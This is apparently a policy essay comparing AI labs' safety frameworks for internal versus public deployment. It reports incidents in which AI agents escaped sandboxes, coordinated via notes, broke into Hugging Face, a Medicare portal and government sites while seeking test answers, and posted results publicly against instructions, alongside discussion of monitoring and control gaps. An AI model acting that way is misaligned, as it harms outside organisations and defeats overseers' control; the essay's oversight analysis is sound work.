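For AI research, version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set a threshold at fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. A model that reached it needed ASL-3 security and a written case that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how Anthropic had reduced them. OpenAI's High threshold for self-improvement, which measures something different, requires only security controls. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold, but found it increasingly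 hard to rule this out with confidence. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage.

Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite, took effect on February 24, 2026, the same day that wide internal use of Mythos Preview began. It introduced roadmaps that set out the company's safety goals, and risk reports in which Anthropic puts numbers on the danger from the models it has deployed. Three updates followed:

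- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for AI research. It concerns a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities advance, and not a doubling in researchers' productivity.
- Version 3.2, later in April, let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers.
- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and the rules for updating the risk assessment of a single model between regular reports.

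What a report on "deployed models" covers depends on what the company counts as deployed. Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview covered internal use, but a report can come out after internal use has started. The safeguard before staff could use Mythos Preview was the 24-hour check, which Anthropic added for that model.

### Meta defines deployment broadly, then qualifies it

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lists five kinds of deployment. The first is internal deployment, in which only Meta personnel can use the model. The others range from access for a few vetted outsiders to publishing the weights. A model is High if deploying it could substantially contribute to a catastrophe through cyberattacks, chemical or biological weapons, or loss of control. Meta then deploys it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Together, these rules require safeguards before employees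 use a High model.

But Meta adds that "not all actions or requirements" apply to every kind of deployment, and some of the most specific requirements concern release. If a model is High in chemistry or biology, Meta will not deploy it "externally" without strong evidence that its safeguards withstand attack. As an illustrative standard, the model must refuse or answer safely at least 80 percent of the time on a test of dangerous biology questions, and at least 40 percent when testers use a typical range of tricks to get around its refusals. Meta gives no such figure for internal use.

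Meta's reason is that cyber and biological catastrophes are more likely to come from hostile users of released models, while loss of control is about as likely with any kind of deployment, "including internal deployment." Like Google, Meta distinguishes by risk pathway. It also recognizes that internal use can sometimes pose biological risks. A model can reach the Critical level for biology if it could meaningfully contribute to a catastrophe before full deployment, which Meta says could happen through theft of the weights, internal use or the model's own autonomy.

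Meta's cyber tests are less demanding for internal use. Meta tests the base model for internal deployments, but for its apps and for access by outside developers, it also tests the model with extra software and tools. Employees may use the same tools, in which case the internal tests could underestimate what they can do with the model.

Meta, too, publishes a report on a frontier model's dangers and safeguards when it releases the model. It regularly assesses the risk of catastrophe from its internal use of models and gives the relevant authorities a summary "as appropriate."

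Meta's current framework is broader than its first for High models but softer for Critical ones. In 2025, the instruction for a High model was "Do not release," which did not obviously restrict internal use. It is now "Deploy with mitigations," and Meta defines deployment to include internal use. For a Critical model, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations."

| Framework | What counts as deployment | Required for internal use | Added before release |
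|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | No definition; some agents "deployed only internally" are covered | High: security controls, plus misalignment safeguards for large-scale use if High in cyber. Critical: safeguards during development | Misuse safeguards for biology, chemistry and cyber |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (until February 2026) | Use by employees or customers | Security and deployment standards for weapons; security and a case on misalignment for AI research | No separate stage: the same standards cover both groups |
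| Anthropic, version 3 | Risk reports cover "deployed models"; Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview included internal use | Assessment in risk reports | Assessment in risk reports |
| Google, version 3.1 | Separate definitions of internal, high-risk internal and external deployment | Security measures; misalignment and research safeguards for high-risk use | Full capability assessment and misuse safeguards |
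| Meta, version 2 | Five kinds, including internal | Safeguards at High, with exceptions by type of deployment; assessments of internal risk | Strong evidence of resistance to attack in chemistry and biology; a public report |

### Where a definition does the exempting

Google states its exemption for misuse openly, and anyone can dispute the reason for it. Other exemptions are harder to challenge because they depend on a word whose meaning the company controls.

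OpenAI's misalignment requirement depends on whether use is "large-scale," and Google's on whether it is "high-risk." Suppose five engineers let an agent manage the computers on which a company trains its models, while five thousand of their colleagues use a chatbot to edit emails. OpenAI might not count the engineers' use as large-scale, but Google would probably count it as high-risk. Their colleagues' use is harmless, even though it is widespread. If the rule is meant to stop a model from doing damage, Google's criterion is better, because the damage depends more on what the model can reach than on how many people use it. However, Google still decides which uses are high-risk, and it gives only two examples.

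The word "deploy" causes more trouble because so many duties depend on it. A company might train a powerful model, use it for a year to write code and run experiments, and never release it. Under Google's rules, the deadline for a full capability assessment would never arrive, although the company might assess the model anyway. Under Meta's, internal use would count as deployment, but the company would not have to publish a report without a release. Under OpenAI's, the company would have to test the model if it might plausibly reach a new threshold, but the misuse safeguards required at High would never clearly become due. These rules are written for models that will be released, so a model kept internal is permanently exempt from requirements that apply only at release.

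A company could avoid this by tying each safeguard to the event that creates the danger. Security controls could start when the weights become worth stealing, misalignment safeguards when a model gets tools and permissions it could use to do serious damage, and misuse safeguards when the model becomes available to anyone who might misuse it. OpenAI already does this with security controls for High models, and Google comes close with misalignment safeguards. For misuse, Google holds that its controls on employees are enough for now, while OpenAI limits the biological rule to external deployment without explaining why.

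## Do fewer and vetted users justify lighter safeguards?

Google justifies its own exemption by saying that employees are much less likely than customers to misuse a model, and OpenAI could defend its biological rule the same way. Almost anyone can use a public AI service, and the company that runs it knows little about most users. A few may want to make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. The company can't tell in advance which ones, so it applies refusals and filters to everyone.

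A developer has fewer employees than public users, and it knows who they are. It has interviewed them, can check their backgrounds, and can see what they do on its computers. An employee who asked a model for help with nerve gas would risk dismissal and prosecution. If misuse safeguards exist because strangers may have bad intentions, most of the danger is absent when the users are staff. A claim to an exception needs a difference like this, which bears directly on the reason for the rule.

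Misuse safeguards also hinder honest work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many cybersecurity defenders had been facing high refusal rates on frontier models. The fewer malicious people in a group, the larger the share of a filter's refusals that falls on people who meant no harm.

### Trust as a safeguard

OpenAI's framework contains a formal version of this argument. To show that its misuse safeguards for a High model are good enough, the company can claim that the model reliably refuses to give malicious users dangerous help, or that monitors will catch those users before they do too much damage. It can also claim "trust-based access," which means that the people who get the model won't use it to cause severe harm. Any one of these claims is enough if it covers every plausible known route to such harm.

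OpenAI says that several things could support a claim of trust, including identity checks, an established relationship with the customer, and usage rules written for particular users. It suggests testing that trust by widening access in steps while monitoring carefully for abuse. The company therefore has to support its trust in users with evidence and keep checking it.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) applies the same thinking to people outside the company. It argues that "risk isn't defined by the model alone" and also depends on the user, signs that the user is trustworthy, and the level of access. This is a good answer to critics who think two groups using the same model must always have the same safeguards.

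### An example with hypothetical numbers

A rough estimate of misuse is the product of three numbers: how many people use the model, what share of them would seriously try to cause a catastrophe with it in a given year, and how likely such a person is to succeed. The figures below are hypothetical, and nobody knows the real ones. The share of malicious users is set at one in 100,000 for both the public and the company's staff.

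| Who uses the model | Users | Malicious users | Chance that each succeeds | Expected successes per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The public, without misuse safeguards | 10,000,000 | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| The public, with misuse safeguards | 10,000,000 | 100 | 1% | 1 |
| Staff, without misuse safeguards | 5,000 | 0.05 | 20% | 0.01 |
| Staff, with misuse safeguards | 5,000 | 0.05 | 1% | 0.0005 |

In this example, staff without misuse safeguards carry out one hundredth as many successful attacks as a public with them. Safeguards prevent 19 successful attacks a year by the public and fewer than 0.01 by staff, a 2,000-fold difference. The whole gap comes from headcount, because the example assumes that employees are as likely to be malicious as the public. If background checks made employees ten times less likely to be malicious, staff without safeguards would carry out 0.001 successful attacks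 a year instead of 0.01.

However, the group is so small that one person can change the result. Suppose a foreign intelligence service recruits one employee who has the skill to use what the model provides and access to a version that rarely refuses. If this person has a 50 percent chance of success, the expected number of successes among staff rises from 0.01 to about 0.5, half the figure for the public service with safeguards. An intelligence service has much more reason to recruit someone at an AI company than a random member of the public, so the rate of malicious users may be higher among employees than among the public, even after vetting.

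The estimate also leaves out how much harm each success would cause. A chance of 1 in 100 per year might be tolerable for an attack that kills a few people, but not for one that kills millions. This may be why OpenAI stops relying on its staff's good character at the Critical threshold, where its safeguards must also withstand malicious insiders.

### When the trusted user is not trustworthy

Companies do not assume all their employees are harmless. OpenAI (2025) reported investing significantly in "insider threat safeguards" to protect its research infrastructure, including the weights of unreleased models. OpenAI says in its governance framework that it screens and trains employees and contractors and monitors for unusual activity. It also runs models in sandboxes that restrict outgoing connections by default.

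Screening works best against people who already look suspicious when they apply, and does much less against an employee who is blackmailed three years later. When Anthropic excluded "state-compromised insiders" from its ASL-3 security standard in 2025, it limited what the standard had to stop but did not make such insiders any less likely. A misuse filter on internal accounts would be meant to stop these same people.

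A background check also can't establish who is using an employee's account. OpenAI's framework requires staff to log in with multi-factor authentication on company-managed devices. The company takes a similar precaution in Daybreak, its program for giving vetted outside cybersecurity defenders less restricted models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), individual members have had to use hardware security keys since September 1, which makes it harder for a thief to use a trusted person's account.

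Contractors and partners make it difficult even to count a model's users. On the day Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a small group from a private Discord chat gained access to the model. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays Bloomberg's account. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group combined that person's access with details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training startup Mercor, and guessed where the model was. About two weeks later, the group reportedly still had access.

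The group had not used Mythos Preview for cyberattacks, and The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that Anthropic found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. The breach undermines the assumption that a company knows who its few users are, though it isn't evidence that Anthropic's employees are untrustworthy, since it came through a vendor's systems. David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access through the roughly 40 partner companies. He considered a leak nearly inevitable.

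The chance of success depends on which version of a model people can use, and for testing, companies need versions that rarely refuse. OpenAI published figures that give an idea of how much refusals matter. It measured how often its models completed requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login system or chaining several software flaws into one attack:

- GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5 percent of the requests with its usual safeguards.
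- The same model completed 2.0 percent for approved defenders, for whom OpenAI had removed the filters around it.
- GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0 percent.

On this test, removing the filters made almost no difference, while retraining the model removed nearly all its refusals. The test measured whether the model completed requests, not whether an attack would succeed. "Lighter safeguards" for staff could mean either change. Trust in a whole workforce might justify switching off a filter, but a company needs much better grounds for giving everyone a version that almost never refuses.

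### Risks that do not depend on the user's intentions

If every employee were honest, none would misuse the model, however dangerous it was. But a hacker could still steal the weights, and the model could still do something nobody asked for.

Having fewer users reduces the risk of theft a little, because there are fewer passwords to steal. But once a thief has copied the weights, restricting access to 5,000 vetted employees no longer helps, because the thief decides who uses the model. So besides screening its staff, OpenAI encrypts unreleased weights, logs access to them, and uses controls such as requiring several people to approve access.

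A model's own unauthorized actions depend even less on how trustworthy its users are. When OpenAI announced on September 1, 2026, that its model Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, it identified two pathways to severe harm: misuse, and unauthorized actions by the model "even in the absence of a malicious user." It said the second pathway "applies to both internal development and external deployment."

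OpenAI had tested for this kind of behavior. It gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and planted bait in the surrounding security systems, to see whether they would attack those systems instead of doing the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its public version's safeguards, tried to reach the bait in 56 percent of tests in which OpenAI had instructed it to develop exploits, while Astra never did. The testers had asked for hacking but not for an attack on the bait, and vetting them would not have changed the result. OpenAI later cautioned that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

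According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra models had to pass alignment tests before internal use, then went through a period of restricted use before the company made them widely available to staff as coding agents. Whenever Astra uses tools, a monitoring system checks for misaligned behavior and can alert people, who can stop the work. OpenAI based its customer monitoring on this internal system. For misalignment risks, then, the company applied safeguards to its own use first, which is the opposite of what critics who allege a double standard would expect.

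### Would a bank get the same exemption?

A company that exempts its staff because they are few and vetted should be willing to exempt other groups that are as small and as well vetted. On the hypothetical numbers above, a bank's 200-person security team has a stronger claim to an exemption than the developer's 5,000 employees, because without misuse safeguards the team would account for 0.0004 successful attacks a year, compared with 0.01 for the employees.

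In cybersecurity, developers make exceptions for outsiders. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) names Goldman Sachs among the partners that received Mythos Preview. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the cybersecurity part of the model's system card, Anthropic's classifiers monitored the partners' requests but did not block any, because the users were trusted defenders.

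OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models, and Daybreak Red also gives access to specialized hacking models such as GPT-5.6-Cyber. Companies and governments can apply for access, and individuals can apply for Blue. So OpenAI and Anthropic are willing, at least for cybersecurity, to apply to outsiders the same argument they could use for their own staff. These programs are weaker evidence about biology, where a company would have to decide whether to trust a university laboratory as much as its own employees.

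Outsiders must meet strict conditions, though. Under OpenAI's terms for organizations, a customer may give access only to its own personnel who have a valid need, and it is responsible for everything they do with that access. The customer must report any suspected misuse immediately, and OpenAI can suspend its access at any time. Approved government users may do only defensive work that supports an approved mission. Even after granting approval, OpenAI leaves reduced refusals off by default, and it offers reduced refusals on its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, only through Daybreak Red.

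OpenAI doesn't consider vetting sufficient by itself, either. Its *Request Daybreak Access* states that the company's checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work alongside its other safeguards.

One reason to be stricter with a bank than with staff is that a developer can observe its own staff more easily. OpenAI warns that it may limit its more permissive models where it can see less of what users are doing, for example when customers reach a model through another company's platform. But some employees may be able to reach the weights or the monitoring system, which a bank can't do.

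The risks from small exemptions also add up. If 1,000 banks each had a 200-person team without misuse safeguards, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.4 a year, 40 times that for the developer's staff. A developer can therefore agree that each bank poses less risk than its own staff and still limit how many banks it approves. The number of approved users already mattered in practice in April, when OpenAI was expanding its program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

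The difference in the evidence OpenAI asks for is harder to justify. A bank has to explain what it wants the model for and convince OpenAI that its people are trustworthy. No rule clearly requires anyone to make the same case in writing for OpenAI's own staff when they use a model with High biological ability. OpenAI may be accepting weaker evidence for its own exemption than for other people's. It screens its employees, so it may well have good evidence about them, but then it would take little effort to put that evidence in writing.

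### Which safeguards trust can replace

OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards." Inside a company, this principle would give some employees more access than others. A biosecurity researcher who tests what a model knows about pathogens can't do the job if a filter blocks the answers. A colleague in accounting may be just as trustworthy but has no use for those answers. Keeping the filter on for that colleague would barely affect their work, and it might stop someone who has stolen their password from getting the answers.

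The same reasoning applies more strongly to model versions that rarely refuse requests. A company can justify giving one to a named team that needs it for safety tests, for as long as the tests last, but would struggle to justify giving it to everybody.

Trust in users is not a reason to drop identity checks or usage logs, because a company uses them to find out whether that trust is justified. It is also not a reason to relax misalignment safeguards, which protect against the model and not its users. The company must also keep its security controls, because they protect against outsiders it has never vetted.

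OpenAI's biological rule for High models therefore exempts more than the argument justifies. It treats employees in biosecurity and accounting alike, and it would apply unchanged if the workforce grew tenfold. Google's exemption for internal misuse is equally broad.

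## Does keeping a model inside the company contain it?

Trusting employees does nothing to stop a model from acting on its own, but a developer can argue that keeping the model inside the company contains that risk. An unreleased model runs on the company's own machines, where staff decide what it can connect to, monitor what it does, and can switch it off. If it misbehaves, on this argument, the damage stays inside the company. Millions of strangers may be using a released model, on computers the developer has never seen.

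Containment would be a relevant difference, because safety thresholds exist to prevent severe harm and nearly everyone who could suffer that harm is outside the company. But whether a model is contained is a question of fact, and four things would have to be true:

1. The barriers are strong enough for the model behind them, even if it is very good at finding flaws in software.
2. The company can see what the model is doing wherever it could cause damage.
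3. Someone stops the model before the damage is done.
4. Containment works better inside the company than it does for customers.

The argument for containment depends on a difference between internal and external use. Customers usually reach the most advanced models over the internet, while the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents. The developer can monitor customers' requests and cut off their accounts, so it can stop a released model too. Internal use adds control over the computers on which the model acts, whereas a customer might connect an agent to a payroll system without telling the developer.

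Containment also does little to prevent misuse. An employee who gets instructions for making a pathogen can walk out of the building with them, however well the company has sealed off the model. So the containment argument can't justify leaving out a filter on biological questions. It also can't justify weaker protection against theft, since that protection helps keep a model inside. The argument applies mainly to the model's own unauthorized actions, about which there is a good deal of evidence from 2026.

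### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers to share, while OpenAI was testing how well the models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, and in each one a model must try to exploit a software flaw. OpenAI ran it without the filters that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability (OpenAI, 2026).

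Two models were involved. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already buy in a version with safeguards. The other was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, the prototype caused most of the damage. It was comparable in scale to Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents.

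The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could reach a shared internal service that supplied software packages. Trouble with this service had begun two months earlier, in May, when agents in training runs faced tasks they couldn't complete because they couldn't access the necessary files. Some began leaving notes for one another on the service, asking for what they needed. By May 26, agents had used the service to get onto the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and some of the forbidden connections.

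On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alarm the next day, and responders traced the activity to the test, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' traffic brought the service down on July 4. OpenAI then discovered the intrusion, took the service offline and blocked the routes it had found. It resumed its hacking tests on July 7.

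Agents had internet access again on July 8. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, and between July 11 and 13 they broke in. They ran code on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face's users, collected credentials for other systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single unit to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

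OpenAI attributes the agents' behavior to cheating. The test's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved, some of which may be impossible. These 198 make up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to assess the models' behavior independently.

Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. It had to rebuild the affected servers and replace its credentials. It found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The agents also used four accounts on four other services, one of them as a staging post for the attack, and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data.

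Hugging Face caught the attack before OpenAI did. On July 16, it announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had contained the attack and told law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its own data was safe. On July 19, an alarm went off about suspicious activity in OpenAI's research systems, where agents from another unreleased model had gained control of some of the company's cloud infrastructure. While investigating, OpenAI realized on July 20 that its own agents were probably behind the Hugging Face breach, and it said so publicly the next day.

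The barriers failed, and the warnings did not lead anyone to stop the runs in time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) draws the same conclusion from the technical report. Agents first got onto the internet through the service on May 26, and OpenAI did not begin shutting down ExploitGym across the company until July 20, 55 days later. Being able to stop a run is of little use if the people in charge don't think the situation is serious enough to stop it.

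OpenAI changed a great deal afterward:

- It removed the shared package service from the research environment, and now requires untrusted model code to run in stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network controls.
- With its expanded monitoring of training and evaluations, it aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitors surface a problem. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.
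- It is building tools that can stop every evaluation of a given type at once.
- It is extending alignment tests to models that it uses only internally.
- It is writing rules on which kinds of model behavior staff must escalate, and on who can decide to halt a run.

### The customers' version had better safeguards

OpenAI wrote in August that it had concentrated its monitoring on employees' use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. The monitoring was "not applied to all inference and training runs using tools." (Inference means running a trained model.) The company estimates that its present system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

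This admission is partly good news for internal deployment, since employees' everyday use was among the things OpenAI watched most closely. But it also means OpenAI could not observe everything its models did on its own machines. A company that says "we monitor our internal models" may be monitoring only some of them.

The other admission is more damaging. On September 1, OpenAI said that, based on retrospective testing, it believes the safeguards then on its released products "would have prevented the Hugging Face incident." The technical report describes what customers had and the test lacked:

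- Filters check customers' requests for dangerous hacking. They would have flagged the models' riskier ExploitGym answers as unsafe.
- Standing instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tell the model to stay within bounds. With the customer version of Codex and these instructions, models' tendency to attack systems outside the test fell to less than one percent of its previous level.
- An optional "auto-review" mode has a second model check actions that need special permission. It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run OpenAI tried it on.

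OpenAI calls some of these experiments preliminary, and it ran them after learning what had gone wrong. Flagging most dangerous actions also doesn't mean stopping all of them. Still, a company has no obvious motive to exaggerate how much better it protected its customers than it protected the rest of the world.

OpenAI had left the safeguards off because it was testing hacking ability. That is a good reason to remove the filters, but a much weaker reason to leave out a reviewer that stops agents from attacking systems outside the test. Such a reviewer would probably have made the results more accurate, because an agent that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the task.

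In July, GPT-5.6 Sol was running both inside the company and with customers, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The customers' version had filters and, if they wanted it, a reviewer. The version in the lab had neither, and it took part in breaking into another company. It is hard to find a clearer failure to meet the requirement that containment work better inside the company than outside.

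### Testing, training and everyday use

The Hugging Face breach happened during an evaluation, which is not normally considered internal deployment. A defender of the exemption could reasonably say that the breach proves little about ordinary work. Testers had removed the safeguards, told the models to hack, and given them some tasks that may have been impossible, none of which happens when an engineer asks a model to tidy up some code.

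A company can restrict a model most tightly during evaluations, because a model under test needs access to almost nothing, while a model at work needs real code, real data and often the internet. If agents can get out of a sandbox designed for hacking tests, the looser restrictions on working agents are unlikely to be stronger.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives better evidence, drawn from actual use. It describes a general-purpose model that the company designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model took unwanted actions that none of the existing tests had caught. OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of a model's actions, since each step can seem harmless by itself. When OpenAI replayed several of the sessions in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught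 considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. In one of the missed cases, the model explored other machines without a good reason and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees.

OpenAI restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards. This is how containment ought to work. Few people had the model, and the company was watching and stopped when something went wrong. OpenAI published the account on July 20, the same day it connected its agents to Hugging Face.

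Even here, some of the effects reached people outside the company. In one evaluation, the same model had instructions to post its results only to the company's internal chat. It spent an hour finding a way past its sandbox and then published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already read it, and six later record-setting entries in the same contest cited it. The results were harmless, or even useful, but OpenAI could not have taken them back if they had been dangerous software.

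### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent also broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. On June 19, an internal agent without the usual safeguards was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it turned to the Medicare portal and retrieved both public and non-public files.

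The agent was probably in training or under evaluation, since OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of such runs. But its assignment had nothing to do with hacking, which weakens the defense that models attack outside systems only when testers ask them to hack something. One of the agents that probed OpenAI's package service in May had been trying to fill in a spreadsheet.

OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information, deleted anything, or kept a way to get back in. Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

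OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, almost eight weeks after it happened. The company told the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tips from the public. For most of that time, nobody at the agency could have known there was a flaw to fix. The agency's staff saw the email the next day, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent it. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese criticized the company's response.

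### Anthropic's models on real websites

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four similar cases, in which its model Claude gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. All four happened during hacking evaluations built by an outside partner. Testers told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection live, so there was no barrier for Claude to defeat.

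Anthropic found the first three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. The scan missed a fourth case, from January, which was discovered in August while the company was gathering transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, covers internal deployment. It describes four kinds of behavior. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on what it could fetch. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified the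 agencies and briefed the White House.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Haiku 4.5 is a small model that had been on sale for months, so even a model with modest abilities can affect people outside the company if its tools reach the open web.

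Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the earlier four and says the known cases had minimal impact. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for internal evaluations. This is sensible for tests, but it would be much harder to impose on employees who need Claude to look things up.

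| Incident | Setting | How the company found out |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Evaluation, with warning signs in earlier training runs | An alarm three days after Hugging Face's announcement |
| OpenAI's long-running model | Limited internal use; the GitHub post came from an evaluation | Monitoring during limited use |
| Medicare portal | Probably training or evaluation | A review of old runs, within eight weeks |
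| Anthropic's four hacking-test cases | Evaluation | Searches of old transcripts, about seven months later in one case |
| Anthropic's website cases | Evaluation and internal use | An investigation of both settings |

Most of the serious cases come from evaluation and training rather than internal deployment. But a framework that exempts internal use tends to leave out evaluation and training too, because its strictest requirements begin at release. The case OpenAI handled best was the one in which it treated internal use as a deployment, with a small first group of users and close monitoring.

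### What the companies can say in reply

Nobody is known to have died or lost patient records in any of these incidents, and none comes close to severe harm as OpenAI defines it. The companies found and published most of the cases themselves, and they discovered several only by reviewing enormous numbers of old transcripts.

They have also improved their monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the monitoring of Astra extends to training and evaluation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects attempts to escape a testing environment, blocks them before they take effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched recent evaluations of its unreleased models and found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox tooling to reach forbidden systems.

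A developer can also stop internal work more easily than it can withdraw a product, because no customers depend on it. This is a relevant difference between internal use and release. OpenAI had shut down all known work with the prototype's model family by July 23, three days after it understood what had happened. It found and shut down one more version on July 29, and later paused some of its training for two weeks.

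These improvements matter a lot, but they are safeguards on internal models. A company that cites them shows that it can protect its own use properly, which is hardly a reason to require less protection.

The limited harm is some evidence of what the agents in Hugging Face's systems were trying to do, but very little evidence that the barriers work, since those had already failed. The agents had administrator-level access at a company whose files developers all over the world download. They were looking for the answers to a test and didn't tamper with those files, but agents with a more harmful goal might have.

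If containment justifies lighter safeguards for a developer, it should also justify them for a hospital that runs an agent on a sealed network, monitors it constantly and promises to switch it off at the first sign of trouble. But the developer would surely want to inspect the hospital's network before agreeing, and OpenAI plans to give outside testers recommended security controls for riskier work with Astra. It would be fair to expect a developer to hold its own sandboxes to at least that standard and to have someone else check them.

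### METR's review of Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2, among others. It argues that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment across all situations, and that the company would probably prevent milder misalignment from causing a catastrophe. For internal use, it describes some monitoring that reviews what a model has already done, as well as sandboxes, checks on code changes and blocking classifiers that can prevent an action. Only the preventive measures help much against a model that can do serious damage in minutes.

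For misalignment that the company knows about, or that appears only in certain situations, the report calls catastrophic harm from external use "unlikely compared with internal usage." If that is right, internal use is the riskier setting for this pathway, which contradicts the containment argument.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of a catastrophe from its models' misalignment was low as of July. They worked only from the internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

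Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

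It makes sense to rely first on a model's limited ability when there is little evidence that other safeguards work. If the model can't carry out a catastrophic plan, the company is safe from one even if its monitors miss things and its sandboxes have flaws. But the model doesn't become more capable when customers get access to it, so its limited ability is no reason to treat internal and external use differently.

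Relying on a model's weakness for safety also stops working as models become more capable. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If companies keep their strongest future models for internal use only, those models would be the least likely to be too weak to cause a catastrophe, and their developers would have to rely on barriers, monitoring and staff's willingness to stop a run.

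## Which risks are greater when the developer is the user?

Anthropic's August risk report treats internal use as the more likely source of a catastrophe from some kinds of misalignment. If that is right, a framework should be strictest about internal use rather than setting fewer requirements for it. Critics made this argument well before the breaches of 2026. METR published a short version in January 2025, and researchers at the safety lab Apollo Research published a much longer one that April.

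### Dangerous before anyone can buy it

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* begins with ordinary products. Carmakers crash-test new cars before selling them, and toymakers check for choking hazards. Testing before sale makes sense for these products because the customer is most at risk.

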